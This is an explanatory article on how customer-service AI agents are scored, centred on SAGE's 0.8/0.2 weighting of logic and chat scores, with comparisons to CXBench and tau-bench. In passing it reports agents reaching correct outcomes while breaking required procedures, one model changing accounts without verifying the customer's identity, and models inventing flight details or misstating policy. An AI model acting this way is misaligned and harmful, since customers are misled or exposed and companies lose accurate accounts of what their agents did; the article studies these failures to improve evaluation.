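# Scoring AI agents separately on logical compliance and chat quality, and weighting the two scores

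## What the two scores measure and how they are combined

A customer-service agent is a computer program that talks with a company's customers and handles their cases. Today's agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a great deal of text to write text. Developers connect the model to the company's databases so the agent can rebook flights and issue refunds as well as talk with customers. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing how well automatic graders assess agents, lists customer service and code generation as two of the most common uses of agents.

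An agent of this kind has to follow the company's procedure and write good messages to the customer. Some evaluations score these two skills separately. The logic score measures logical compliance, meaning whether the agent read the situation correctly, followed the prescribed steps and took the prescribed action. The chat score measures chat quality, meaning how clear, polite and useful the messages are. Ranking agents then requires a single number, the composite. A common way to get one is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results.

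*SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) weights the logic score at 0.8 and the chat score at 0.2. SAGE is a benchmark, a set of test cases with a scoring rule, and Shi, Gao and colleagues used it to test 27 language models in customer-service conversations in six industries.

The procedure such an agent has to follow is usually written down in a standard operating procedure (SOP). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001) defines an SOP as "a set of written instructions that document a routine or repetitive activity". A customer service SOP contains rules on, for example, who qualifies for a refund and when to hand the customer over to a human.

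A chatbot that departs from a company's rules can cost it money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer whose grandmother had died used the airline's chatbot while looking for flights. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively, which Air Canada did not permit. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812 Canadian dollars, according to Fox Business' *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info*. A grader who looked only at tone and fluency would have had no reason to mark the chatbot's message down.

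### Why earlier benchmarks scored one skill

Most benchmarks before SAGE tested either whether the agent completed the task or how well it talked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a popular test with retail and airline cases, tested task completion. In one of its tasks, a customer (played by a language model) wants to return a water bottle. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed, here two sums of money. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so the agent passes only if both succeed.

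The same request can lead to many different conversations, all of them acceptable, and human graders are slow and disagree with one another. If Yao and colleagues write each task so that only one end state is right, a simple comparison can replace the human grader. But the comparison leaves out most of the conversation. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent would still pass if it broke the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) argues more broadly that a single yes-or-no check on the end state overlooks the quality of the interaction, and that most τ-bench tasks leave extra checks on communication out of the main reward, although the benchmark supports them. *CXBench* (2026), which has 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, separately counts the runs that reach the right outcome through a process that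 breaks the rules.

The standard tool for scoring chat quality is the LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against a rubric (a list of criteria with marks attached). *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and whether the output follows instructions as typical criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that a strong judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But their test used open-ended questions, with no order to cancel or database to leave in the right state, so a good grade did not show whether the graded model could follow a procedure.

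Shi and colleagues describe existing service benchmarks as assessing task completion or dialogue quality "in isolation". As a description of the general habit that seems fair, but there were exceptions. For years, researchers who test dialogue systems on MultiWOZ, a large collection of conversations about things like hotel and restaurant bookings, have reported a combined score:

$$\text{Combined} = 0.5 \times (\text{Inform} + \text{Success}) + \text{BLEU}$$

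Inform measures whether the system found a suitable entity, such as the right hotel. Success measures whether it supplied every detail the user asked for, and BLEU measures how closely its wording matches a set of reference replies. *UBARv2* (2022) credits the formula to a 2019 paper by Mehri and colleagues, and *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) still uses it. The formula is a weighted sum of task performance and chat quality, but a crude one, because similarity to a reference reply is a poor measure of how well the system served the customer.

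Two benchmarks from early 2026 come closer. *Beyond IVR* represents customer-support SOPs as graphs and scores how well the agent follows the required sequence of actions. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* has agents negotiate with unhappy food-delivery customers, and an LLM judge gives them up to 28 points for communication and up to 12 for logic. SAGE combines these approaches by representing the SOP as a graph, scoring each skill, and adding the scores with a fixed formula.

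### The SOP as a graph

An SOP written in ordinary prose contains many conditions that two readers may interpret differently. Shi and colleagues therefore redraw it as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by one-way arrows. Some nodes mark the start and end, decision nodes determine which branch the case follows, and action nodes represent something the agent does.

The choice of branch depends on two kinds of information. Classification fields hold what someone has to infer from the conversation, such as the customer's mood. System information comes directly from the company's records.

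Shi and colleagues print one example in full, a telephone company's procedure for selling and changing packages. It has four classification fields: what the customer wants (to enquire, change or cancel), whether the customer leans towards the recommended package (agree, reject or hesitate), which type of package the customer prefers (data or voice), and the customer's emotion (calm or discontented). The records also show whether the customer is under contract and how large the penalty for leaving it is. The agent can do three things: change the package, say goodbye, or transfer the customer to a human. The procedure has seven stages.

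| Stage | What decides the next step | Where the case goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet; the agent fills in the four fields | Stage 2 |
| 2 | What the customer wants | Enquire: stage 3. Change: stage 4. Cancel: stage 5 |
| 3 | Preferred type of package | Stage 6 for either type |
| 4 | Contract | Under contract: stage 5. No contract: change the package, end |
| 5 | Penalty | Zero: change the package, end. Above zero: stage 7 |
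| 6 | Leaning towards the recommended package | Agree: stage 4. Reject or hesitate: say goodbye, end |
| 7 | Emotion | Calm: change the package, end. Discontented: transfer to a human, end |

In another example, an unhappy customer wants to change packages while still under contract and faces a penalty of 100 (the scenario gives no currency). Stage 1 fills in the fields. The request is for a change, so stage 2 leads to stage 4. The records show a contract, so stage 4 leads to stage 5, and the penalty is above zero, so stage 5 leads to stage 7. Stage 7 sends discontented customers to a human, so the correct path is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and the correct action is the transfer. For a calm customer with the same contract and penalty, the correct action would be to change the package immediately.

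The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, and 87 per cent said it was essential that companies using generative AI for service offer a way to reach a human agent.

The logic score measures agreement with the SOP as written, even where the SOP is odd. For example, a customer who asks to cancel can end up with a changed package, because the scenario contains no action for cancelling. The telecom graph has 36 valid paths, and Shi and colleagues generate conversations to cover all of them. For the rare branches, they start with the path and work backwards to a customer and a set of records that will produce it.

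### Who does what in a turn

A turn is one message from the customer and the agent's response. The customer is a language model, and its instructions contain an intent, a personality, a level of hostility (zero, weak or strong) and the relevant records. The records are included so that it does not invent a contract. In the telecom scenario, it must keep each message between 5 and 15 words long, reveal details gradually and stick to its intent. Because it responds to what the agent writes, the conversation can go wrong and recover in ways that a fixed script does not allow.

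The service agent is the model under test. It receives the conversation so far, the customer's latest message, the company's records and the SOP written out as text. It has to return four things in a fixed, machine-readable format:

- the path, a list of the stages it went through;
- the action it takes;
- its values for the classification fields;
- the chat message to the customer, which in the telecom scenario may run to 40 words at most.

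It also writes a short explanation of its reasoning, but the judges do not get to see that.

Three LLM judges then read the records, the conversation and the agent's chat message. Each judge independently fills in the classification fields, and the majority answer counts as correct. Each judge also marks the chat message against a rubric. Shi and colleagues do not name the models used as judges for their main results.

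The rule engine, an ordinary program, determines the correct path and action by searching for the one path and action that fit the judges' majority values, the records and the graph. It uses no language model, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Shi and colleagues call the result "deterministic ground truth". The search is deterministic, but the fields that go into it can be wrong. If two of the three judges mistake an unhappy customer for a calm one, the rule engine will return "change the package" as the correct action, and an agent that rightly transferred the customer will lose marks.

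### The formulas

The logic score has three parts. Classification accuracy is the share of fields on which the agent agrees with the judges' majority. Path correctness is the share of stages on the correct path that also appear in the agent's path. Action correctness is 1 if the agent chose the correct action and 0 if it did not. In symbols, with $F$ for the set of fields, $p$ for the agent's path and an asterisk for the correct version:

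$$\text{Class} = \frac{\text{fields that match}}{|F|}, \qquad \text{Path} = \frac{|p \cap p^*|}{|p^*|}, \qquad \text{Action} = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

$$\text{Logic} = 0.4 \times \text{Class} + 0.4 \times \text{Path} + 0.2 \times \text{Action}$$

Multiplying by 100 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

For the chat score, each judge gives the message 3, 6 or 9 marks on five dimensions. Linguistic quality (20 per cent of the score) covers grammar and fluency. Anthropomorphism and emotion (25 per cent) asks whether the message sounds natural and has a fitting emotional tone, and content utility (25 per cent) whether the information is accurate and relevant. User satisfaction (15 per cent) concerns whether the reply meets the customer's needs. Instruction compliance (15 per cent) concerns whether it follows the SOP and the description of the action. With $s_{j,k}$ for judge $j$'s mark on dimension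 $k$ and $v_k$ for the weight of that dimension:

$$\text{Chat} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \sum_{k=1}^{5} v_k \, s_{j,k}$$

The equation Shi and colleagues print omits the $v_k$, but their text describes a weighted sum, and their published averages confirm it. Weighting the average scores on the five dimensions by the percentages above gives 62.9, which matches the mean chat score of the 27 models, while a plain average of the five gives 63.7. For the logic score, the weighted average and the mean across models also match, at 64.4.

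A smaller gap is that Shi and colleagues do not explain how they convert the marks, which run from 3 to 9, into a chat score from 0 to 100. The simplest guess is that they divide by 9, which would give even the worst possible message a score of 33. Stretching the scale so that 3 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 100 is about as plausible.

The composite, which Shi and colleagues call the overall assessment score, is then

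$$\text{Overall} = 0.8 \times \text{Logic} + 0.2 \times \text{Chat}$$

Multiplied out, the weights are 32 per cent each for classification and path, 20 per cent for the chat message and 16 per cent for the action. The wording of the reply therefore counts for slightly more than whether the agent took the right final action, at least where the agent has read the fields correctly and followed the path. Shi and colleagues apply the formula to single turns (the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and last of a conversation) to see how performance changes as the conversation gets longer.

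### One turn scored by hand

Suppose the agent's only mistake with the unhappy customer who has the contract and the penalty of 100 is to think the customer is calm. This turn and all its marks are invented. The agent correctly recognizes that the customer likes the recommended package, wants data and is requesting a change. It works through stages 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, decides at stage 7 that a calm customer can have the new package, and makes the change. Then it writes a cheerful message that announces the package and mentions the fee.

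Three of the four fields match, so the classification score is 75. The path is correct and scores 100, because nothing in this case depends on the customer's mood until stage 7 is already on the list. The action is wrong and scores 0.

$$\text{Logic} = 0.4 \times 75 + 0.4 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0 = 70$$

The judges like the prose and dislike the disregard for the SOP:

| Dimension | Weight | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
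|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 20% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropomorphism and emotion | 25% | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Content utility | 25% | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| User satisfaction | 15% | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Instruction compliance | 15% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted mark out of 9 | | 6.90 | 6.15 | 7.20 |

The average of the three weighted marks is 6.75. Divided by 9, that makes a chat score of 75, and the composite follows:

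$$\text{Overall} = 0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 75 = 56 + 15 = 71$$

With the stretched scale, the chat score would be 62.5 and the composite 68.5, so the unexplained conversion changes the composite by two and a half points here. Either way, the turn scores around 70, although the customer gets a penalty charge instead of a transfer to a human. For comparison, the best composite among the 27 models, averaged over many turns, is 72.62. If the agent had read the customer's mood correctly and made the transfer, the logic score would have been 100 and the composite 95, even with the same chat marks.

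### The reason for 0.8 and 0.2

Shi and colleagues justify the two weights in one sentence, saying that the weighting puts procedural rigour first while still taking account of user experience. This is a plausible reason to give logic the larger weight, since a wrong action can leave a customer with a bill, which is worse than the annoyance of a badly worded message. But the same reason would equally support 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.9 and 0.1, so the choice of a four-to-one ratio needs a separate argument.

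Shi and colleagues do not justify the weights they use to combine the two scores. They do not base these weights on the cost of errors to a company or on what customers say they value, and they report no test of whether other weights would change the ranking of the models. For the weights within each score, they say only that the five rubric percentages reflect the relative importance of the dimensions, and they give no reason for the logic score's weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

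## Scoring logical compliance

SAGE's logic score covers the classification fields, the path and the action. A logic score could also cover changes the agent makes to the company's database and statements to the customer that the rules may require or forbid. Designers of a logic score must decide which of this evidence to check, whether a program or a judge should check it, and whether to give partial credit.

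### What to check and who can check it

| What to check | Example question | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Did the agent notice that the customer was unhappy? | A human or an LLM judge |
| Path | Did it look up the contract before the penalty? | A program, given a record of the steps |
| Action | Did it transfer the customer to a human? | A program |
| Final state | Does the database show the refund? | A program |
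| Required disclosures | Did it tell the customer where to send a written complaint? | A program for the timing, a judge for the content |

A program works well for checking things that have one recognisable form, such as a database entry or the order of two tool calls (requests the agent sends to the company's software). It works badly on ordinary language. If the SOP requires the customer's consent before a cancellation, then "yes", "go ahead" and "please do" all count, but a program that searches for "yes" will miss the other two. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) recommends using a program to check format rules and a judge to check rules that need interpretation.

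In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges spot a broken procedure. They generated conversations that follow a set workflow, then replayed each one up to a chosen turn and gave the agent an instruction that made it depart from the workflow. The later messages are still fluent, and each is plausible on its own. In a simplified example, the agent says it has booked a flat viewing before asking which flat.

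Five language models then had to find the turn where each conversation went wrong. Without the workflow, they flagged 72 to 83 per cent of the faulty conversations and missed the right turn by 4.5 to 6.5 turns on average. With it, they flagged 93 to 97 per cent and missed by 1.8 to 2.6 turns. But all five also raised more false alarms, and the worst flagged 82 per cent of the faultless conversations. These were fairly small open models, and stronger judges would probably do better. A compliance judge needs to see the workflow, and its false alarms need checking as well as its misses.

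Some evaluations use a language model instead of a program to score agents. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) uses one to grade each complaint conversation from 1 to 5 on interpersonal handling, process and outcome, then averages the grades for the final score. This is reasonable for complaints, since often no rule sets the right amount of compensation. But a 2 for process does not show which rule, if any, the agent broke.

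SAGE's path check has a different weakness because the agent reports its own path. The agent has no tools to call, so the only record of what it did is the list of stages it gives. SAGE therefore measures whether an agent can state the right path, which is close to following it but not quite the same. The judge in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) is stricter. It accepts only tool outputs and file contents as evidence, and disregards what the agent claims to have done.

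### What partial credit does

Under pass-or-fail marking, an agent that fails only at the last step scores the same as one that made no progress. Qin and colleagues show three runs of one data-analysis task that all failed the official test. The runs met three, five and all nine of the requirements on the paper's checklist. Counting the failed official test as a tenth item gives scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If the judge cannot tell from the log whether the agent met a requirement, it abstains and the item is not counted.

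This finer scale shows changes that pass-or-fail marking misses. Qin and colleagues compared runs with and without a "skill", a package of written know-how for the task. In 879 pairs, the skill did not change the pass-or-fail result, but the partial score rose by more than 0.1 in 20.9 per cent of them and fell by more than 0.1 in 18.7 per cent.

The run that scored 0.9 is also a warning, because the official test rejected the file it had saved. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a high score "can still hide one fatal violation", and they report separately whether a run had any violation at all. Nor is the partial score a strong guide to success. If one picks a passing run and a failing run at random, the passing run has the higher score about 69 per cent of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50. (This uses the score from the log alone, without the tenth item.)

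SAGE mixes the two kinds of marking, giving partial credit for classification and path but none for the action. The path formula is generous. In the telecom procedure, every path includes stages 1 and 2 and has between three and seven stages in total. An agent that lists only those two therefore scores between 29 and 67 out of 100 on path without making any decision about the case.

The formula also ignores order and extra stages. Read literally, it would give a path score of 100 to an agent that listed all seven stages for every customer. It can also miss honest mistakes. Suppose the unhappy customer from the worked example, who faces a penalty of 100, asks to change packages and the agent mistakes the request for an enquiry. The agent goes through stages 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 5 and 7 instead of the correct 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, but still scores 100 for path because its list includes all five correct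 stages.

*AgentLens* (2026), which scores software-writing agents, has a measure like SAGE's that counts the reference steps an agent covered, in any order. It also has a second measure that depends on order and on precision, meaning the share of the agent's steps that belong in the reference. The telecom agent's precision would be five out of seven, or 71 per cent.

The next table applies SAGE's formula to a few invented turns with one mistake each.

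| Customer | The agent's one mistake | Classification | Path | Action | Logic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy, wants a change, penalty of 100 | Mistakes the request for an enquiry | 75 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| The same | Thinks the customer is calm, so changes the package | 75 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| The same | Reads everything correctly, but changes the package anyway | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Calm, enquires, likes the offer, no contract | Mistakes agreement for hesitation, so says goodbye | 75 | 80 | 0 | 62 |

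The second and third agents both wrongly change the package, but the third scores ten points more because it understood the situation, even though it then ignored it. In the last row, the agent politely says goodbye to a customer who had accepted an offer, and its score of 62 is close to the 27-model average of 64.4. An agent can therefore get a middling logic score by understanding most of the case, even if it fails the customer completely.

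### The execution gap

The averages across the 27 models follow the same pattern, at 72.9 for classification, 67.3 for path and 41.7 for action. Shi and colleagues call the difference between the classification and action scores the "Execution Gap". It varies a lot between scenarios.

| Scenario | Classification | Path | Action | Classification minus action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce refund | 88.0 | 66.0 | 29.5 | 58.5 |
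| Airline refund | 72.5 | 64.4 | 29.4 | 43.1 |
| Online education | 80.2 | 67.0 | 43.0 | 37.2 |
| Logistics delivery | 66.9 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| Telecom package | 65.9 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 7.2 |
| Property service | 64.0 | 67.2 | 57.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 72.9 | 67.3 | 41.7 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure of reasoning. They argue that the models understand the customer but cannot work out what the SOP then requires, especially when the procedure has many branches. The gap is widest for e-commerce refunds, which have the deepest decision tree of the six scenarios, with branches for shipping status, fault and the customer's credit level. It nearly disappears in the two simplest scenarios.

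Part of the gap, though, comes from how the scores are calculated. The classification score is an average over fields, while the action is marked right or wrong as a whole and usually depends on several fields. Suppose a case depends on three fields and an agent gets each right 72.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all three right only 38.7 per cent of the time. An agent with flawless reasoning would then have an action score of about 39, or a little more with some lucky guesses. The actual average is 41.7, so the gap in the overall figures could exist without any failure of reasoning.

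The e-commerce result is harder to explain by errors in reading the customer. The agent got 88 per cent of fields right, so the action would have to depend on nine or ten independent fields for such errors to bring the action score down to 29.5. Some of that shortfall is probably a failure to apply the procedure. The action score for only those turns where the agent got every field right would help to check this, but the published tables do not include it. The number of possible actions also matters. The telecom agent has three to choose from, so random guessing would be right a third of the time, whereas the online-education procedure has six refund plans alone.

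Partial credit raises the path scores and narrows the differences between scenarios. In the telecom and property scenarios, path is higher than classification, even though the agent needs the fields to find the path. Shi and colleagues explain that agents pick up marks for the early, easy stages even when they go wrong later, and they call path the "more lenient" measure. Five of the six scenarios have path scores between 64 and 68, while their action scores run from 29 to 57. The action scores are therefore a much better guide to which procedures are hard for these models, although they have the smallest of the three weights.

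### The right outcome by the wrong process

SAGE's agents name an action but do not carry it out. *CXBench*, from October 2026, gives agents working tools and checks the outcome and the process separately. A run that passes the outcome check but fails the process check is a false-pass.

In one of its examples, a customer reports a faulty bank transfer by phone, and the bank wants the report confirmed in writing. Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, requires the bank to say so during the call and give the address. Two agents file identical disputes, but only one mentions the written confirmation. The database records are the same, but the other agent's customer may never learn that the bank is waiting for a letter.

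The 120 tasks are split evenly among banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The 53 rule cards come from published regulations, and each links an obligation to the evidence that would show the agent met it. A program checks the order of events, the agent's permissions and whether the submitted details match what the customer confirmed. An LLM judge uses a checklist to assess everything that needs interpretation. A run fails if any item fails, however minor.

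Seven models attempted every task once, for a total of 840 runs. Of these, 582 (69.3 per cent) reached the right outcome, and 116 (13.8 per cent) passed both checks. Of the 582 runs that an outcome check would have accepted, 466 (80.1 per cent) were false-passes.

| Model | Right outcome (%) | Right outcome and process (%) | False-passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5 | 21.7 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5 | 13.3 | 64.2 |
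| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8 | 15.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8 | 8.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 20.8 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5 | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7 | 15.0 | 46.7 |

Adding the process check changes the ranking. GPT-5.4 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4-mini from last to joint third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ties for first on outcome, drops to fifth. The exact ranking is not very reliable, because the uncertainty is large with 120 runs per model and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons are statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4o-mini almost never follows the full process, despite an ordinary outcome rate.

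Results differ even more between fields than between models. In banking, 94.3 per cent of runs reach the right outcome but only 5.7 per cent pass both checks, so someone who checked only outcomes would think the problem was nearly solved. In telecommunications, fewer runs reach the right outcome (67.1 per cent), but more pass both checks (26.4 per cent).

GPT-5.4 passed the process check in 26 of its 120 runs, and 25 of those also had the right outcome. So when this model followed the process, it almost always got the right outcome, but a right outcome was only weak evidence that it had followed the process. Part of the reason may be that runs that break down halfway also tend to miss required steps.

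In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found the same pattern in τ-bench, where the main reward depends on the end state. They re-examined its retail and airline cases with three models and found that between 27 and 78 per cent of the official successes involved a breach. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68 per cent to 61 on the official measure. When they counted only successes without a breach, Mistral fell to 16 per cent and Kimi to 27.

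### How far the result depends on the checks

The 80 per cent partly reflects the list of checks as well as the language models, as one of *CXBench*'s experiments shows. Normally, the agent prepares a draft, the customer confirms it, and the surrounding software submits it. In a second mode, the agent submits the draft itself, and GPT-5.4's rate of passing both checks fell from 20.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent, or from 25 runs to one.

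Almost all of this collapse came from a few checks that no longer suited the situation, though it looks like an agent misusing its new powers. The scoring still contained rules against the agent submitting anything, even though submitting was now its job. Dropping the most obvious of these rules raised the count from one run to nine. Dropping all the checks on how the submission happened, and keeping everything else, raised it to 22, compared with 25 in the normal mode under the same scoring. That difference of three runs in 120 is well within chance.

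Single rules matter much less. When the developers removed each of the 35 program-checked rules that had ever failed in turn, the largest effect came from an insurance rule requiring the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. Without it, Qwen3.6-Plus would have passed 24 tasks instead of 18. This rule comes from an institution's workflow, not from the regulations, so people could reasonably disagree about whether breaking it should fail a run.

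Sharma and colleagues provide a clearer case of trivial rules inflating a violation rate. They extracted every explicit rule they could from the instructions given to agents in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect official reward. In 48 of them (83 per cent), the agent had broken at least one rule. However, 449 of the 723 violations they counted across all of Claude's runs were of the same rule, against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would notice. In one run, the agent also broke a rule against subjective comments by telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". A rate of "at least one violation" treats these lapses the same as the seven instances in which a different model, o4-mini, made changes to an account without verifying who the customer was.

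Overlapping checks also distort the score. Sharma and colleagues point out that one breach can fall under two rules and be penalized twice, and that one early error can cause a series of later ones. SAGE's design has this problem. An agent that misreads agreement as hesitation loses marks three times, for the field, the path and the action.

### When the violation is in the message

In the *CXBench* results, an agent's words affect its logical compliance as well as its chat quality, so checking its actions is not enough to score compliance. Of the 466 false-passes, the program alone caught 38, the program and the judge both caught 99, and the judge alone caught 329. If the developers had relied on the program alone, they would have reported that 53 per cent of all runs were right in both outcome and process, instead of 13.8 per cent.

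The judge's checklist mostly covers what the agent tells the customer. It includes the content of required disclosures, whether the agent got clear consent, and forbidden statements, such as promising a result the company cannot guarantee or unlawfully threatening to cut off someone's electricity. In one insurance run, the agent gave the required notices with its first draft of a claim review but did not properly carry them over when it corrected the draft. The customer confirmed the corrected draft and the software submitted it, so the outcome was right, but the judge failed the run partly because of the notices.

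Cao and colleagues score actions and statements separately within compliance. One check tests whether the agent obeyed the policy, and another tests whether it described the policy truthfully. A third compares the prices, dates and confirmation numbers in its messages with the company's records. In the airline cases, false statements about policy or data accounted for 35 per cent of GPT-5's violations, 55 per cent of Mistral's and 65 per cent of Kimi's. All three models had perfect marks for tone, even though Mistral invented flight details and passed the data check in only 45 per cent of its airline runs.

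A logic score based only on paths and actions leaves out a large part of compliance. In SAGE, the message to the customer counts only towards the chat score. An agent that invents a rule about refunds, but lists the right stages and picks the right action, can still have a logic score of 100. The remedy is to count required and forbidden statements towards the logic score, which means using a judge to check them.

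That judge will make mistakes. The CXBench developers had an expert review 120 runs by GPT-5.4-mini, and the judge agreed with the expert on 88.3 per cent of them, though a judge that failed every run would have agreed on 77.5 per cent. The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fails but only 23 of its 33 passes, a precision of 69.7 per cent. The judge was on balance too lenient, which would make the true rate of compliant runs lower than the reported one. But the developers had used the same 120 runs to tune the judge, and the only expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. A second judge, run on 720 of the recorded conversations, reached the same process verdict as the first in 92.2 per cent of cases, although it raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent.

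### Errors in the answer key

SAGE's rule engine inherits any mistakes the judges make in the classification fields. Suppose each of the three judges gets a field right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right 97.2 per cent of the time. With four fields, about one turn in nine would have at least one wrong entry in the answer key.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since language models tend to find the same things ambiguous. The judges also see the agent's reply before they label the customer's mood, so a soothing reply might make the customer seem calmer. Shi and colleagues tested models from the Qwen family one at a time as the only judge, and some were consistently stricter than others on both logic and chat. If the ground truth were deterministic, an agent would have received the same logic score from every judge. Using three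 judges should reduce this variation, but Shi and colleagues do not report comparing the majority labels with human labels.

Writing the answers by hand does not remove the problem. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that omitted a legitimate way of handling the case, so an agent lost its reward for making a permissible change to the database. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) studied the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, a later, corrected version. They asked two language models to rate how well the expected behaviour complies with the airline's policy, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 5.3 and 3.8. They were low partly because the expected behaviour typically gives only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. Such a short answer key can be used to check whether the case ended correctly, but not whether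 the agent took the right steps to get there.

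## Scoring chat quality without measuring compliance twice

A chat score has no answer key, because no program can compute the one correct way to tell a customer about a contract fee. The score therefore depends on the rubric and the judges. It is hard to write a rubric that excludes compliance, which the logic score already measures, and to find judges who can assess the writing separately from the decision.

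### Writing and grading the rubric

SAGE's rubric gives each mark of 3, 6 or 9 an anchor, a short description of the messages that deserve it. The highest and lowest anchors are, in shortened form:

| Dimension | Weight | 9 marks | 3 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 20% | Fluent, professional, perfect grammar | Poor grammar, unclear |
| Anthropomorphism and emotion | 25% | Natural, empathetic | Mechanical, wrong emotion |
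| Content utility | 25% | Accurate, comprehensive, to the point | Irrelevant or incorrect |
| User satisfaction | 15% | Resolves all concerns, polite, helpful | Fails to address the customer's needs |
| Instruction compliance | 15% | Follows the SOP and the action requirements perfectly | Significant violations |

Some of these anchors combine qualities that don't always occur together. A curt message that solves the customer's problem fits neither anchor for user satisfaction, and two judges may reasonably give it different marks. Because there are only three levels, moving one step on a dimension with a weight of 25 per cent changes a judge's chat score by at least 8 points out of 100.

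Written criteria are still much better than none. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges agreed less with human ratings when they weren't given the criteria. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made judges more consistent across different wordings of the prompt, and that the choice of scale affected their reliability.

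Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with human scores. For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, three annotators scored the same 200 complaint conversations. Their rankings correlated at 0.81 for interpersonal handling, 0.83 for process and 0.77 for outcome, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores from GPT-5, the main judge, correlated with the combined human ratings at 0.83, 0.81 and 0.79 respectively. GPT-5 therefore agreed with the combined ratings about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, although the comparison slightly favors GPT-5 because a combined rating is less noisy than any one person's.

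Correlation alone can hide a difference in strictness. Llama 3.3 70B did almost as well on interpersonal handling, with a correlation of 0.79, but its marks were off by an average of 0.70 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.35 for GPT-5. Shi and colleagues report neither figure for SAGE because they do not compare their judges' chat marks with human ones.

### How much of SAGE's chat score is about conversation

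The first two dimensions in SAGE's rubric concern the writing. The other three, which carry 55 per cent of the weight, depend partly on whether the agent took the right action. A message about the wrong action does not follow the SOP and is unlikely to be accurate or satisfying.

Suppose an agent writes well but takes the wrong action, and the judges give it 9 for the first two dimensions and 3 for the other three. If the marks are divided by 9, its chat score is 63. A second agent does everything right but writes mechanical prose, so it gets 3 for the first two dimensions and 9 for the rest, and scores 70. The 27 models average in the sixties, and a chat score in that range could come from either kind of agent. The first agent's wrong action also counts against it twice, lowering its composite by 16 points through the logic score and another 7 through the chat score.

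*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes the general problem that a weighted sum assumes each criterion contributes independently, even though some depend on others.

This calculation assumes that the judges notice the mistake, but in SAGE they may not. In Shi and colleagues' formula, the judge receives neither the SOP graph nor the action the agent named, so a judge scoring instruction compliance has to guess from the message whether the agent complied.

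The published averages fit this explanation. Instruction compliance has the highest average of the five dimensions, at 71.8, while action correctness averages 41.7. For airline refunds, the two figures are 73.1 and 29.4. These scores are not strictly comparable, since instruction compliance is graded and action correctness is right or wrong. But the order of the scenarios is also odd, because the telecom scenario has the highest action correctness of the six and the lowest instruction compliance.

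In the turn scored by hand earlier, all three judges gave 3 for instruction compliance because the agent charged an unhappy customer instead of transferring her. If they had trusted the cheerful message and given 9, the chat score would have risen from 75 to 85 and the composite from 71 to 73. It would be better to take compliance out of the chat rubric, because judges would count it twice if they had the SOP and can reward messages that merely sound compliant if they don't.

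| Present dimension | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | Keep |
| Anthropomorphism and emotion | Keep |
| Content utility | Ask whether the customer can tell what has happened and what to do next; move accuracy to the logic score |
| User satisfaction | Ask whether the message responds to what the customer wrote; leave solving the problem to the logic score |
| Instruction compliance | Remove; let a program check simple limits such as the 40 words |

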